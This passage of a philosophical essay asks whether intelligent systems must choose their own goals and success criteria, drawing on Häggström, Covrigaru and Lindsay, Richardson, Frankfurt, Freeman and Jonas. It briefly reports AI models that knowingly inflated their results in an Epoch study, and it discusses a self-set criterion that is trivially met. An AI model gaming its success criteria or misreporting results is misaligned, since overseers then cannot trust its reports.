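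Müller and Cannon listed thoughts that they said a superintelligent Go player couldn't have, such as that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström replies that it could consider this thought and reject it as false, because for a system whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. He points out that greater intelligence makes a system less likely to accept some statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

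Häggström acknowledges that this reply depends on there being no moral truth that would motivate the system regardless of its goal. For such a truth to protect people, objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, knowing them would have to make it act on them, and they would have to favor human survival. He doubts that the first three conditions all hold, but admits that his defense of stable final goals is partly circular because it assumes they don't. He still thinks the risk argument is sound, because uncertainty about morality lowers the risk without removing it.

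Häggström states the argument using a single sense of "intelligence", but his version applies most clearly to a system that judges everything else by one definite final goal. People don't seem to be like that. He suggests that our goals may change because we are confused about what we want, not because we become more intelligent. That is possible, but a person who gives up a career because she has come to think it harmful doesn't obviously understand herself less well than before.

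### Which disagreements are about words

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets an aim for research. Borrowing from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, he proposes judging a working definition by how close it is to ordinary usage, how exact and simple it is, and how much useful research it leads to. Researchers can disagree about how much each criterion matters even when they agree about the machines themselves.

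Two engineers could agree about everything a system can do, now and in the future, and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent if people choose all its final goals. Ordinary usage favors the broader definition, which doesn't require a system to choose those goals. A wartime codebreaker doesn't choose which messages to decode or decide what counts as a correct solution, but people would still say the work takes intelligence. The open-ended definition is inexact, though it might still lead to useful research on how goals develop.

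Once everyone agrees on who did what, the question of whether Deep Blue's intelligence belongs to its designers is also mostly about words. Sutton's claim about scaling, however, is a real prediction. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviewed the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and found that methods built around human knowledge helped at first but eventually lost to methods based on search and learning. This is good evidence that letting machines work out more for themselves produces better machines. But people chose the task in all four fields, so it isn't evidence that machines need to choose their final goals.

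Sutton doesn't require intelligent agents to choose their final goals. One of his principles is that all goals amount to maximizing a single "externally received number". His list of what AI still needs, in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"*, includes continual learning, planning and knowledge that a system can learn at a high level, but not choosing final goals.

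Weinbaum and Veitas's disagreement with Legg and Hutter is partly about words, but it also suggests a prediction. If solving given problems doesn't develop the kind of intelligence needed to form new ones, then systems trained only on given problems should remain poor at finding new problems, however good they become at solving the ones they are given. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's checkers confirmed in November 2026, shows that a system can do outstanding work when people have set the goal and a computer can check the result. It doesn't settle this prediction, because mathematicians had identified the problem in 1859. A better test would be to have systems propose research questions and have experts judge years later which ones had been worth asking.

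If "general" refers to what a system can do, Deutsch's position also implies that a machine that could never reject its makers' standards should fail at some tasks that a freer machine can do. An obedient machine that matched people at everything, including overturning accepted theories, would be evidence against his position. If he replied that the machine still wasn't general because it couldn't disobey, the dispute would again be about what "general" means.

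Müller and Cannon disagree with Häggström about what very capable systems would do. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that he picture a system's final goal moving through the space of possible goals as the system reflects, and ask where it could stop. It could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but at only one point if every intelligent agent discovers and follows the same moral truth. There could also be a moderate number of stopping points, which would give designers some, but not complete, freedom to choose where a system ends up.

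Researchers could look for such movement by giving systems of increasing ability the same goal, offering each good reasons to abandon it, and counting how many do. The results would be hard to interpret for systems that learned from human writing, because they would have absorbed a great deal of human moral thinking along with their abilities. If the more capable systems gave up a harmful goal more often, the cause might be what they had read rather than a tendency for intelligence to lead to better goals.

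## What it means to choose a goal or standard oneself

People who disagree about whether an intelligent system must choose its goals often mean different things by "choose". A rover that picks one of the rocks in view, a program that works out that it has to open a door, and a person who gives up a career have all set themselves a goal in some sense, but a system that can do one of these may not be able to do the others.

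### Five ways to set a goal

Suppose the owner of a house goes abroad for the summer and tells a gardener, who could be a person or a machine, to "keep the garden nice". The gardener could then set goals in five ways:

- *Selecting* is picking a goal from a list that already exists. The owner left a list of jobs on the kitchen table, and this morning the gardener decides to do the weeding.
- *Deriving* is working out a means to a goal. The ground is too hard for weeding, so the gardener decides to soak the flower bed first.
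- *Specifying* is making a vague goal definite enough to act on and to check. A clipped lawn and a meadow full of butterflies could both count as nice. The gardener decides that this garden should have flowers in view of the terrace all summer, and paths that nobody gets wet legs walking along.
- *Revising* is replacing a goal with a different one. In July the village food bank runs out of vegetables. The gardener decides that the garden ought to be useful rather than nice, digs up the lawn and plants beans.
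- *Originating* is taking up a goal that neither serves nor replaces an earlier one. One night the gardener sees an unfamiliar moth, and from then on tries to record every species that visits.

Some systems described earlier fit one of these quite neatly. EISBot selected from four kinds of goal, the General Problem Solver derived its subgoals, and Beaudoin's motivator generators are meant to originate goals.

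*Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (Covrigaru and Lindsay, 1991) defines a goal as a pair made up of the system's current state and a set of final states, any of which would achieve the goal. This definition helps distinguish derived, specified and revised goals. The final states of a derived goal usually fall outside those of the goal it serves, since a soaked flower bed is not yet a nice garden. A specified goal's final states fall within those of the older goal, because a garden that meets the specification is one kind of nice garden. A revised goal allows final states that the old one ruled out, such as rows of beans where the lawn used to be.

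A word like "nice" has no precise boundary. Some gardens are clearly nice and others clearly aren't, and specifying the goal settles the cases in between. If a gardener lets the grass grow, an owner who hates meadows may therefore say she has changed the goal, while she says she only made it definite.

Deriving and specifying can also be hard to tell apart. O'Connell (2024) argues in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought* that what counts as a means depends on the agent's reasons for having the end. Pulling up clover is a means to a nice lawn if the owner wants the lawn to look even, but it defeats her purpose if she wants the lawn for the bees.

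### Selecting without creating

Arie Covrigaru and Robert Lindsay wanted to explain why most people would call a dog intelligent, and perhaps even a worm, but not a chess computer. They proposed that the chess computer lacks autonomy. They assumed that dogs and computers are both deterministic in principle, so they couldn't define autonomy as unpredictability.

According to Covrigaru and Lindsay, an autonomous system has several top-level goals, not just subgoals, and selects which to pursue. A chess computer has a goal, but it can only ever try to win. An autonomous system doesn't have to create any of its goals. A person who goes to the movies instead of watching television at home has made an autonomous decision even if she already had both goals.

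They did not require a system to create its goals, for two reasons. First, adding goals is too easy. A computer running UNIX acquires a goal whenever a user starts a program, and a random generator could produce goals indefinitely, yet neither seems autonomous. Second, truly new goals are impossible. A system either adopts a goal from outside or constructs it as a subgoal, so its initial structure determines, in one way or another, all the goals it will ever have.

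The second reason is not convincing. A melody can be new even if the composer's brain and experiences completely determined it. If Covrigaru and Lindsay are right about initial structure, no system is the ultimate source of its goals, but a system can still have goals that nobody had before.

Covrigaru and Lindsay also distinguish *achievable* goals from *homeostatic* ones. If a mother asks her son to do the dishes, he achieves the goal when the dishes in the sink are clean. If a butler tells a new maid to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cabinets, she never finishes, because she has a new achievable goal whenever the cabinets run low. "Keep the garden nice" is also a homeostatic goal. Covrigaru and Lindsay think an autonomous system needs some homeostatic goals to last.

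They end with ten criteria. People will see a goal-directed system as autonomous to the degree that:

1. it selects which top-level goal to work on at any given time;
2. it exists for much longer than it takes to achieve one goal;
3. it remains viable in a varying environment;
4. some of its goals are homeostatic;
5. it always has a goal that it has not yet achieved;
6. it interacts with its environment by processing information;
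7. it responds in varied and complex ways, including fluid, adaptive movements;
8. it attends to some stimuli and ignores others;
9. no outside agent needs to control any of its functions, actions or decisions fully;
10. it needs no more programming once it has started.

By the first criterion, a robot whose only goal is to keep the garden nice is like the chess computer. It may switch cleverly between weeding and mowing, but these are subgoals. If its designers add the separate goal of keeping its battery charged, it can select between two top-level goals, though it created neither. The criterion is not demanding, since a robot mower that stops mowing to recharge already partly meets it.

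The number of top-level goals also depends on how one describes the system. A designer could combine the garden and the battery into a single goal of minimizing total cost, as McKenney and Ruml did for their Navy ship, and the robot might behave exactly as before. Covrigaru and Lindsay could accept this, because they hold that a system's autonomy depends on how an observer describes it. But this dependence makes their first criterion less useful for finding out what a system can do.

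Their account is stricter than Freeman's in one respect, since he was content with one ultimate goal. Unlike Freeman's, though, it doesn't require a system to create subgoals or judge its own success.

### The regress argument

One can argue along similar lines that no system chooses all its own standards:

1. To choose a standard for a reason, a system has to apply another standard.
2. Either the system chose that other standard for a reason too, or it did not.
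3. If it did, premise 1 applies again.
4. No system can have made an infinite series of such choices.
5. Therefore, any system that chooses standards for reasons relies at some point on a standard that it did not choose for a reason.

A gardener wants flowers in view of her client's terrace because the client likes to sit there. She cares what the client likes because she thinks people should do a job the way the client would want it done. If someone keeps asking why, she will eventually have to say that she was brought up that way, or that it just seems right to her.

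She could break the chain by choosing a standard at random. But then it is hard to see why that standard should be more her own than one somebody gave her. So in practice the last standard in the chain comes from the system's designers, upbringing or biology.

In *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments* (2012), the philosopher Vincent Müller writes that a system can set its own goals only within the limits set by features of its design that can't be changed. He regards setting goals as a way of pursuing higher-order goals, because people use higher-order goals to evaluate their present ones when they decide to change them.

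Nine years later, Müller argued in his paper with Cannon that a superintelligent system should be able to question its goals. The two positions are compatible if the system has a higher-order goal that could give it a reason to question its present one. Häggström's paperclip maximizer has no such goal, so he expects it to keep maximizing paperclips.

The regress argument shows that a system must start from some standard it did not choose, but not that it must keep that standard. The 19th-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that one can rationally resolve a conflict between two principles only by appealing to a third that is more general and better supported. This leads to a single highest principle, which nothing could revise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) explains, John Rawls thought people can also revise a general principle because they are confident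 about a particular case.

Suppose the gardener grew up believing that a garden should be neat, cheap to run and good for birds. To save money and help the birds, she relaxes her idea of neatness and leaves the dead seed heads standing over winter. Years later, her love of a particular garden leads her to decide that low cost matters less than she thought. She may eventually hold none of her original standards in their original form, although she relied on some standard in every judgment. Müller's limits could still apply to her, since she may not control how her mind revises standards.

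The argument rules out the idea that an intelligent system must choose every standard it judges by. It applies to people as much as to machines, so it can't show that only people choose their standards. It also doesn't count against Freeman, who let the builder prescribe the ultimate goal.

### The triviality objection

Conversely, choosing a criterion may be too easy, because a system that is free to choose its success criteria can choose ones it already meets. A gardener who has done nothing for six weeks could decide that "nice" means "green", a standard that a garden full of weeds would meet. Similarly, a thermostat that could move its set point to the current room temperature would always have an error of zero. It would never turn on the heater, and the room would cool to the outside temperature.

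If such choices count, even a very simple device could judge its success by criteria of its own design, so requiring a system to do this would be worthless as a test of intelligence. Nobody would learn anything from a system's success by such a criterion either.

Covrigaru and Lindsay's definition of a goal seems to prevent a system from counting a test it already passes as a goal, since it requires that the current state not be one of the final states. But a gardener could still meet the definition with a trivial goal, such as pulling up one weed. The definition also excludes the goal of staying in a good state, as they acknowledge, so it doesn't cover standing instructions such as "keep the garden nice".

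Philosophers have a similar problem with reasons for action. Suppose that having an end always gives a person a reason to take the necessary means. A gardener who decides on a whim to arrange the plants alphabetically would then have a reason to dig up the asters. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, call this "bootstrapping", because people could create reasons simply by adopting ends that they have no reason to adopt. They describe two ways to avoid it:

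- One can say that an end gives a person reasons only if it meets some independent standard.
- One can say that rationality requires only consistency. The gardener must either dig up the asters or drop the plan, and dropping it is just as good.

Only the requirement of an independent standard helps with success criteria. Requiring consistency doesn't help, because a gardener can consistently count weeds as nice for being green.

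The regress argument shows that a system that chooses criteria for reasons must also have a standard it did not choose. If that standard governs its choice of criteria, the system can't pick whatever it likes. The regress and triviality objections therefore weaken each other, because the unchosen standard that seemed to limit the system's freedom can also keep its choices from being trivial.

Much then depends on the unchosen standard. If the gardener cares above all about avoiding effort, "green" is a good choice. The standard also has to control what the system does, and the models that knowingly inflated their results in Epoch's study show that this is far from certain.

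### Whether people deliberate about ends

The regress argument goes back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. He wrote that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. They assume the end and ask what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until they reach something they can do now, which becomes their first step. The General Problem Solver did much the same when it worked back from a box in the wrong room to a door the robot could push.

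Aristotle thought deliberation had to stop at both ends of this chain, or it would go on forever. At one end is the goal. At the other are particular facts that people have to perceive, such as whether a loaf has been baked properly. Applying success criteria also depends on perception, because however carefully a baker defines a good loaf, somebody has to look at the bread to see whether it is done.

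David Hume, by contrast, thought people start from their desires. He wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", so desires provide the ends and reason finds the means. On this view a person can derive new goals from her desires by reasoning, but reasoning alone can't give her a goal to start from. She can revise some goals, because one desire can count against another. Wallace and Kiesewetter give the example of someone whose desire for leisure would get in the way of her professional success, which matters more to her.

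On Hume's view, the triviality objection is easy to answer because people usually can't change their desires at will. A hungry person, for example, stays hungry even after redefining "full". This answer is less convincing when applied to a machine that can change its own settings.

Wallace and Kiesewetter also point out a difficulty for people who follow Hume because they doubt that there are objective norms. The principle that one should take the necessary means to one's ends is itself an objective norm, since it is supposed to apply to people whether or not they want to comply with it. Consistent skeptics would have to give up that principle too.

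Aurel Kolnai contradicted Aristotle in the title of his early 1960s paper "Deliberation Is of Ends". *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists him among the philosophers who think all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. This view has some merit. Suppose the gardener could clear a path with either a hoe or weedkiller. If she cared only about the path, she could calculate which is quicker. But she also cares about the frogs in the pond and about her back, so she has several ends to weigh when she deliberates.

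That still doesn't extend to her highest ends. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, notes that in Kolnai's final account, the ends people deliberate about serve further "themes" or "interests". Kolnai's view is therefore compatible with the conclusion of the regress argument.

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, tried to show that Aristotle left room for reasoning about ends. Translators often make Aristotle say that people deliberate about "means", but the Greek phrase covers anything that is "toward" an end. Wiggins pointed out that this includes both things that cause the end and *constituents* of it, which are things you partly achieve the end by having. A hose helps to produce a nice garden, for example, while roses in bloom are part of one. Deciding what the constituents are is a way of specifying the end, and Wiggins argued that Aristotle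 regarded this as an intellectual problem.

Cammack rejects this reading. She argues that if deliberating about what leads to an end included deciding what the end is, Aristotle's distinction between the two would disappear. When he discusses how to define happiness, he uses verbs for searching and defining, never the verb for deliberating, which he reserves for choices between actions within a person's power. In Cammack's view, he thought human beings pursue happiness by nature and doctors pursue healing because that is what medicine is for, so nobody chooses these ends.

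Their dispute matters more for understanding Aristotle than for this question, because Cammack agrees that people can reason about how to specify an end, even if Aristotle would not have called it deliberation. She also argues that an end can be rational although nobody chose it. If so, a system can start from a goal someone gave it and still reason about how to specify that goal.

Reasoning can also lead people to revise their ends. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, Elijah Millgram's 1991 dissertation, argues that learning what the things one wants are really like can show that one's desires are incompatible, so that reason requires a change. For instance, a gardener might want both a lawn without a single insect and a family of hedgehogs, then learn that hedgehogs eat insects.

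### Why specifying fits Freeman's demands best

In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the company Matra Transport invested around half a billion francs in a transport system called Aramis. A passenger would enter a destination and ride there without changes or stops. In *Specificationism*, Millgram (2008) imagines a commuter who says that we should build it, and replies, "build what?" The description was still too vague for a supplier to bid on a part, or for anyone to test whether a given vehicle met it.

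Henry Richardson developed the best-known account of how people fill in such a goal. In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) describes specification as a relation between an initial end and a more specific one, and distinguishes it from finding a means and from applying a rule. Applying a rule strictly requires reading it as covering every possible case, and Richardson thinks the ends people start with are looser than that. For example, "Keep the garden nice" doesn't mean "do whatever makes the garden nicer, in all circumstances". A gardener who stops watering the lawn during a drought can regard this as part of working out what the instruction means.

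Specifying a goal can meet both of Freeman's demands at once. Suppose the gardener defines exactly what she means by a nice garden. From June to September, at least three kinds of plant must be in flower in view of the terrace, and the grass on the paths must stay below 10 centimeters. This is a success criterion she designed herself. It also gives her subgoals, such as having something in flower in late August, because these are parts of the garden she is trying to produce.

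The other ways of setting a goal don't fit as well. Selecting or deriving a goal can provide subgoals but leaves the criterion unchanged, as with the courier who chose her own route but had to get a signature by noon. Revising or originating an ultimate goal goes beyond what Freeman asked.

Specifying also fits his demands because it requires a goal that someone else has left vague. If the owner had said "cut the lawn to 4 centimeters every Friday", the gardener would have had nothing to specify. Any criterion she set herself would have either matched the owner's or been wrong. So it makes sense to demand that a system design its own success criteria only to the extent that its goals are vague. Goals such as "do good research" often are, but goals such as "hold the room at 20 degrees" rarely are.

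A system can also use a definite criterion to decide when to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes Candace Vogler's view that reasons for action usually point towards the action's completion. Someone who has finished making a salad but obsessively keeps chopping nuts is acting irrationally. For a standing goal like the gardener's, the criterion determines when she can leave the garden alone and when she has to step in.

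Contrary to the triviality objection, making a goal definite can make failure easier to detect. If only two kinds of plant are in flower on 14 August, the gardener has failed by her own test, but if her standard had been only "nice", she could have persuaded herself that she had succeeded.

The gardener can still write a bad test, or an easy one. Suppose she puts three pots of supermarket flowers on the terrace wall and lets nettles take over the beds. She passes her own test, but the owner can say that the garden isn't nice, and will be right even though she never defined "nice". The test can therefore still be judged, to some extent, against the vague goal it was meant to make definite. The owner can recognize a clear failure from outside, as Albus wanted, but leaves the detailed standard to the gardener, as Freeman wanted.

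The vague goal leaves some choices open. Richardson's earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, discusses how people can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily, and how their other ends, which may conflict, bear on the best way to specify it. If the gardener knows that the owner has hay fever and plans to sell the house in October, she has reasons to avoid a meadow and keep the edges tidy. If she has no reason to prefer pink flowers to white ones, an arbitrary choice does no harm.

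### Goals that somebody designed

If a system sets a goal in any of these ways, it may still be unclear whether the goal is really its own. This problem is different from the one in the credit argument, which was about who deserves credit for a machine's intelligence.

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed an account of which desires are most fully a person's own. People have desires about their desires. An addict, for example, may crave a drug and also want the craving not to control what he does. Frankfurt thought that even if the addict gives in, he identifies with the wish to resist, and the craving is in a sense alien to him. A creature that didn't care which of its desires it acted on would not have a will of its own in this sense.

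A machine could have a similar structure. Suppose a garden robot overwaters because its trainers rewarded quick results. If it also has an internal evaluator that marks overwatering as a fault, and it tries to stop, then overwatering is not its own goal, in roughly the way that the craving is not the addict's own. But this structure alone can't be enough to make a goal the robot's own. A programmer could add a line of code that approves every goal the robot has, and that wouldn't make the goals any more its own.

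The regress also returns, because the addict did not choose his wish to resist the drug either. It is unclear why that wish should represent what he really wants just because it is about another desire. Frankfurt later emphasized the difference between how strong a desire is and how important its object is to the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this idea evocative but says it gives relatively little insight into how people reflect on what they want.

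On Frankfurt's account, where a desire came from matters less than how it fits with the rest of a person's mind. A goal can be one's own even if its starting point was unchosen, because otherwise nobody would have any goals of their own. Three gardeners might all care about birds without having chosen to, one because her parents took her birdwatching every Sunday, another because of a lifelong fondness for animals that evolution may have given our species, and the third, a robot, because engineers trained it to. Many people feel that a goal can't belong to a machine if engineers put it there, but the two human gardeners didn't choose their starting points either.

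If the parents set out to raise a child who loved birds, and succeeded, most people would still say that the love is hers. So the fact that engineers intended the robot to care about birds, while natural selection has no intentions, may not show that the robot's goal isn't its own.

Engineers might also have far more precise control than parents. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a goddess who assembles a fertilized egg atom by atom because she knows that, thirty years later, the resulting man will make a particular decision. He has an ordinary childhood and thinks as clearly as anyone. Some readers conclude that he isn't responsible for the decision. Others conclude that the goddess's planning makes no difference, because his mind works exactly as it would have if the same egg had formed by chance. The case is about responsibility, but readers could disagree in the same way about whether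 his goals are his own, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

A better reason for treating the robot differently is that its makers may still be able to change it. Covrigaru and Lindsay say that others can influence an autonomous entity only through its senses, so they can teach it but not reprogram it. Parents can argue, praise and punish, but they can't directly edit their daughter's preferences. Müller defines autonomy as a relation, in which one agent is autonomous from another to the degree that it pursues its goals without the other's input. By this definition, a robot could be quite autonomous from the engineers who built it if they then left it alone, and less so if they corrected it every night.

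The daughter can also grow up, meet people who find birds boring, and ask herself whether she cares about birds only because of those Sundays. A robot that can't recognize its concern for birds as one of many possible preferences can't ask this. But that is a limit on its ability to revise goals, and a person could have the same limit.

Neither difference follows from being designed. Engineers could build a robot that examines its goals and then stop interfering with it, and someone could, in principle, rewrite a person's preferences with drugs or surgery. Design therefore doesn't seem to prevent a goal from being a system's own, unless living things have a source of goals that machines lack. Müller mentions a tradition in biology that holds that only living systems, which continually produce and maintain themselves, can truly have goals. He advises against building that view into the definition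 of autonomy from the start.

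## The argument from living organisms

Freeman thought that living things get their goals from the way their brains work. He had recorded electrical activity in animals' brains for decades, and his theory of what he found led him to demand, in his letter of March 2000, that intelligent machines create their own subgoals and success criteria. Some philosophers and biologists go further and argue that a system can have goals of its own only if its existence depends on what it does, which is true of a bacterium but not of a chess computer.

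### How a hungry animal finds food

In *Self-organizing brain dynamics and movement goals*, Freeman (2001) traces his term "intentionality" to Thomas Aquinas and gives it three aspects. *Intent* means that an animal is directed toward a future state. *Unity* means that it combines its senses into one picture and its muscles into one coordinated movement. *Wholeness* means that it develops over its lifetime into a single self, within the limits of its genes and surroundings. None of this requires language, and Freeman sees intentional behavior even in salamanders.

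When a rat is low on energy, sensors in its gut and brain detect this and, together with hormones, shift the front part of its brain into a new pattern of activity. For Freeman, hunger is this pattern. The goal of finding food arises in the limbic system, an evolutionarily old group of brain areas that includes the hippocampus. Commands then go to the muscles, and the rat starts to search and sniff.

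A rat that smells food can't locate it from one sniff. Suppose the smell has a strength of 5, the rat takes a few steps to the left, and the next sniff gives 7. The increase is a reason to keep going left only if the rat remembers the first sniff and knows which way it has moved since. The limbic system combines this information, which is one reason Freeman thought it was the organ of purposeful behavior.

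Whenever the limbic system issues a command to move, it also sends copies to the sensory areas, a process Freeman calls *reafference*. The copies prepare these areas for the changes the movement will cause and make them more sensitive to what the animal is looking for. Kozma and Noack (2017), in *Freeman's Intentional Neurodynamics*, give the example of someone who sips from what looks like a cup of milk and is startled to taste orange juice, because the brain had prepared for milk. The animal learns from such mismatches between what it expected and what it sensed.

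Like a brain, a thermostat compares what it senses with a target. Freeman (2004), in *How and Why Brains Create Meaning from Sensory Information*, accepts the similarity and calls the feedback device an evolutionary precursor of the brain's mechanism. But a thermostat has little history, cannot learn and cannot set its own target.

Both of Freeman's demands make sense on this theory. The rat itself decides to go left, and its learned expectations determine whether a sniff counts as progress. The rat did not design its hunger, but Freeman does not require that.

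### What the recordings show

Freeman placed grids of 64 electrodes, eight by eight, on the surface of animals' brains. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of thousands of nerve cells, so the grid maps activity across a patch of cortex. When an animal perceived something it had learned to recognize, a characteristic pattern appeared. The cortex left its previous state within 3 to 7 milliseconds. The new pattern formed within another 25 to 35 milliseconds and lasted 80 to 100. This happened two to seven times a second.

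When the researchers changed the reward that came with a smell, or trained the animal on another smell, the pattern for the original smell changed slightly, although the chemical was the same. Freeman concluded that the pattern reflects what the smell means to the animal.

He explained this using *attractors*, which are patterns of activity that a system tends to settle into. The system is like a ball rolling over a landscape in which each smell the animal has learned has its own valley. A sniff sends the ball into one of the valleys. Learning reshapes the valleys, and the copies of movement commands tilt the landscape, so in a hungry animal a faint whiff is enough to send the ball into the valley for food. The landscape dissolves when the animal breathes out and forms again with the next breath.

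The recordings are good evidence that perception depends on an animal's history and needs, but weaker evidence about where its goals come from. To explain the origin of goals, Freeman relied partly on older studies of brain damage. Dogs still show remarkably purposeful behavior after surgeons remove the newer parts of the forebrain, but major damage to the inner part of the temporal lobe severely disrupts it. These studies suggest where goals form, but not how. Freeman argued that because activity in the limbic system resembles activity in the sensory areas, the limbic system probably jumps between attractors too, and some of these attractors are goals. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on analogy.

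Kozma and Noack think Freeman's main contribution was to start his cycle with a goal. The neuroscientist Joaquín Fuster had described a similar cycle driven by perception. But where a loop starts depends partly on how one describes it, and Freeman himself wrote that goals emerge from earlier searches and their results. Hunger also depends on signals from the gut. So the rat's goal comes from inside its body, but it still has causes.

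### From a single population to a rover

Freeman saw "no insuperable barrier" to building devices that construct and pursue their own goals. His models of the brain are called K sets, after the biophysicist Aharon Katchalsky. The simplest, K0, describes one population of nerve cells:

d²v/dt² + (a + b) dv/dt + ab v = k G(p)

Here v is the population's electrical activity, p is the rate at which pulses arrive from other cells, and k is the connection strength. G is an S-shaped function that keeps the input within bounds, and a and b determine how fast the activity rises and falls. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7 per millisecond, a very brief input makes the activity rise for 2.5 milliseconds, then fall to half its peak about 5 milliseconds later.

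More complicated behavior comes from connecting populations:

| Model | What it contains | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K0 | One population | Respond to an input and return to rest |
| KI | Two populations that both excite, or both inhibit, each other | Hold a steady level of activity |
| KII | An exciting pair connected to an inhibiting pair | Oscillate regularly |
| KIII | Three KII sets with delays between them | Fluctuate chaotically, like a sensory system |
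| KIV | Several KIII sets | Model how sensory systems and goals interact |

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but small differences in its starting point soon become large. For example, one such rule is to multiply a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself and then by 4, and to keep repeating this with the result. After eight rounds, 0.300 has become 0.45, while 0.301 has become 0.72. Freeman thought that brains need chaos to form hypotheses, because it lets them produce patterns they have never produced before.

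Meystel was unconvinced, and replied in *The Preliminary Discussions* that engineers already used random choices for this purpose. He had done so in the early 1980s to generate designs for robots, and NIST did so at every level of its autonomous vehicle's control system. To answer him, Freeman would have to show that chaos leads to better hypotheses than a random number generator.

In June 2000, Freeman told the NIST board that KIII was a "machine-in-embryo" that could already classify patterns reliably in ways no other system could. The software ran about 100 times slower than the sensory system it modeled, but he expected hardware to do the same tasks in real time. Engineers later built a version of the model on an analog chip. Kozma and Noack report that KIV successfully controlled and navigated a prototype NASA rover, the SRR-2K. They give no figures and no comparison with an ordinary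 controller, and Kozma had helped develop the model, so it is hard to judge how much KIV achieved.

Even taken at face value, KIII's results do little to support Freeman's demands, because people gave it the task of classifying smells. In 2004 he proposed using KIII as the eyes and ears of a conventional computer, which would leave most of the machine's intelligence to the computer. He also wrote that robots could already perform the basic operations of intentional behavior, such as comparing two samples taken in different places, but did less well at integrating those operations into goal states.

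Ordinary neural networks, which lack chaotic dynamics like KIII's, have since become extremely good at classifying patterns, and agents built on them now choose what to practice and write their own subgoals. Freeman may still be right about how brains form goals, but machines evidently don't need the same mechanism to form subgoals.

### Why Jonas thought a torpedo has no purpose

Hans Jonas denied that a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own. A more intelligent control system would not have changed his mind, because he thought the torpedo lacked something that even the simplest organism has.

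An organism constantly uses up energy and materials and has to replace them. A mouse that stops doing this is dead, while a torpedo can lie in a warehouse for ten years and still be a torpedo. Finding its target does the torpedo no good either, since it blows up. One can set out Jonas's argument like this:

1. A goal is a system's own only if it matters to the system whether it reaches the goal.
2. Things can matter to a system only if it has to keep acting in order to exist.
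3. A servomechanism, a machine that steers itself by feedback, exists whether or not it is running.
4. Therefore a servomechanism's goal is not its own.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Jonas defended this premise by appealing to our own experience of being alive. We know what it is like to need something, and he thought we could recognize a simpler form of the same concern in other organisms. *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) describes him as basing the reality of purpose on phenomenology, the study of lived experience, rather than on scientific explanation. This makes the premise hard to test, because a biologist can observe a bacterium swimming towards sugar but not whether the sugar matters to it.

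Needing to keep going in order to exist also can't be enough to give something a goal. A candle flame keeps itself fueled by melting wax, and it stops existing when it goes out, but few people would say it is trying to stay alight. Anyone who wants to base goals on self-maintenance has to explain what a bacterium has that a flame lacks.

### Norms that come from staying alive

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) try to define agency without relying on inner experience. They describe it as "an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and helps to sustain itself by doing so. A system has to meet three conditions to count as an agent.

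The system must define its own individuality. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think the same is often true of robots, which count as single things because their parts move together and do something their designers find useful. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on. A cell doesn't need an observer because its own chemistry produces the membrane that separates it from the water around it.

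Barandiaran and colleagues also require an agent to be the active source of what it does, a condition they call *interactional asymmetry*. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with tiny movements of its wings. They want to count gliding as something the bird does, so they look for the asymmetry in how the bird regulates its exchange with the air rather than in what supplies the energy.

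Finally, the system must regulate its activity according to norms. This requirement distinguishes actions from movements such as a Parkinson's tremor, which comes from the person's own body but isn't aimed at anything. It also excludes the candle flame, which can't do anything about running out of wax.

On this account, the norms come from what the system needs to keep existing. Suppose a cell has 12 units of energy stored, uses 3 an hour and takes in only 1 an hour where it is. It will run out in six hours. If there is plenty of sugar four hours away, swimming towards it is right and swimming away from it is a mistake. That standard follows from the cell's chemistry, so nobody had to write it down.

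If a cell is eight hours away from the sugar it needs, it is already doomed, even though it is still alive and may be swimming in the best direction. A norm based only on whether a cell is alive or dead would not distinguish it from a cell that can still survive. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) addresses this problem with a simulated metabolism connected to a mechanism for swimming up chemical gradients. It looks for a way to describe survival that allows for failures from which an organism can recover, and it separates the processes that establish a norm from the behavior that follows it. In the example, the cell's chemistry determines that it needs sugar, and the swimming mechanism helps it get some.

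That distinction helps interpret Freeman's demand for "criteria of its own design". The cell is the source of its success criterion, but it didn't work out what should count as success, and it can't decide that it no longer needs sugar. The gardener did design her criterion, by working out what a nice garden should be like, though it may have had nothing to do with her survival. So the phrase can refer to two different abilities, being the source of a criterion and working out what it should be, and a system may have one without the other.

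Survival also can't explain every norm. A Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns and dies. If its success depended only on keeping itself alive, it would have done better to stay in the sea. Human standards are even less tied to survival, since a violinist who plays a wrong note is in no danger. Defenders of this approach have to show how these norms develop from simpler ones, or admit that norms can have another source.

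Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly do not restrict agency to living organisms. In principle, engineers could build a machine that met all three conditions, but it would have to produce and sustain itself in ways that ordinary robots do not.

### Deciding what is relevant

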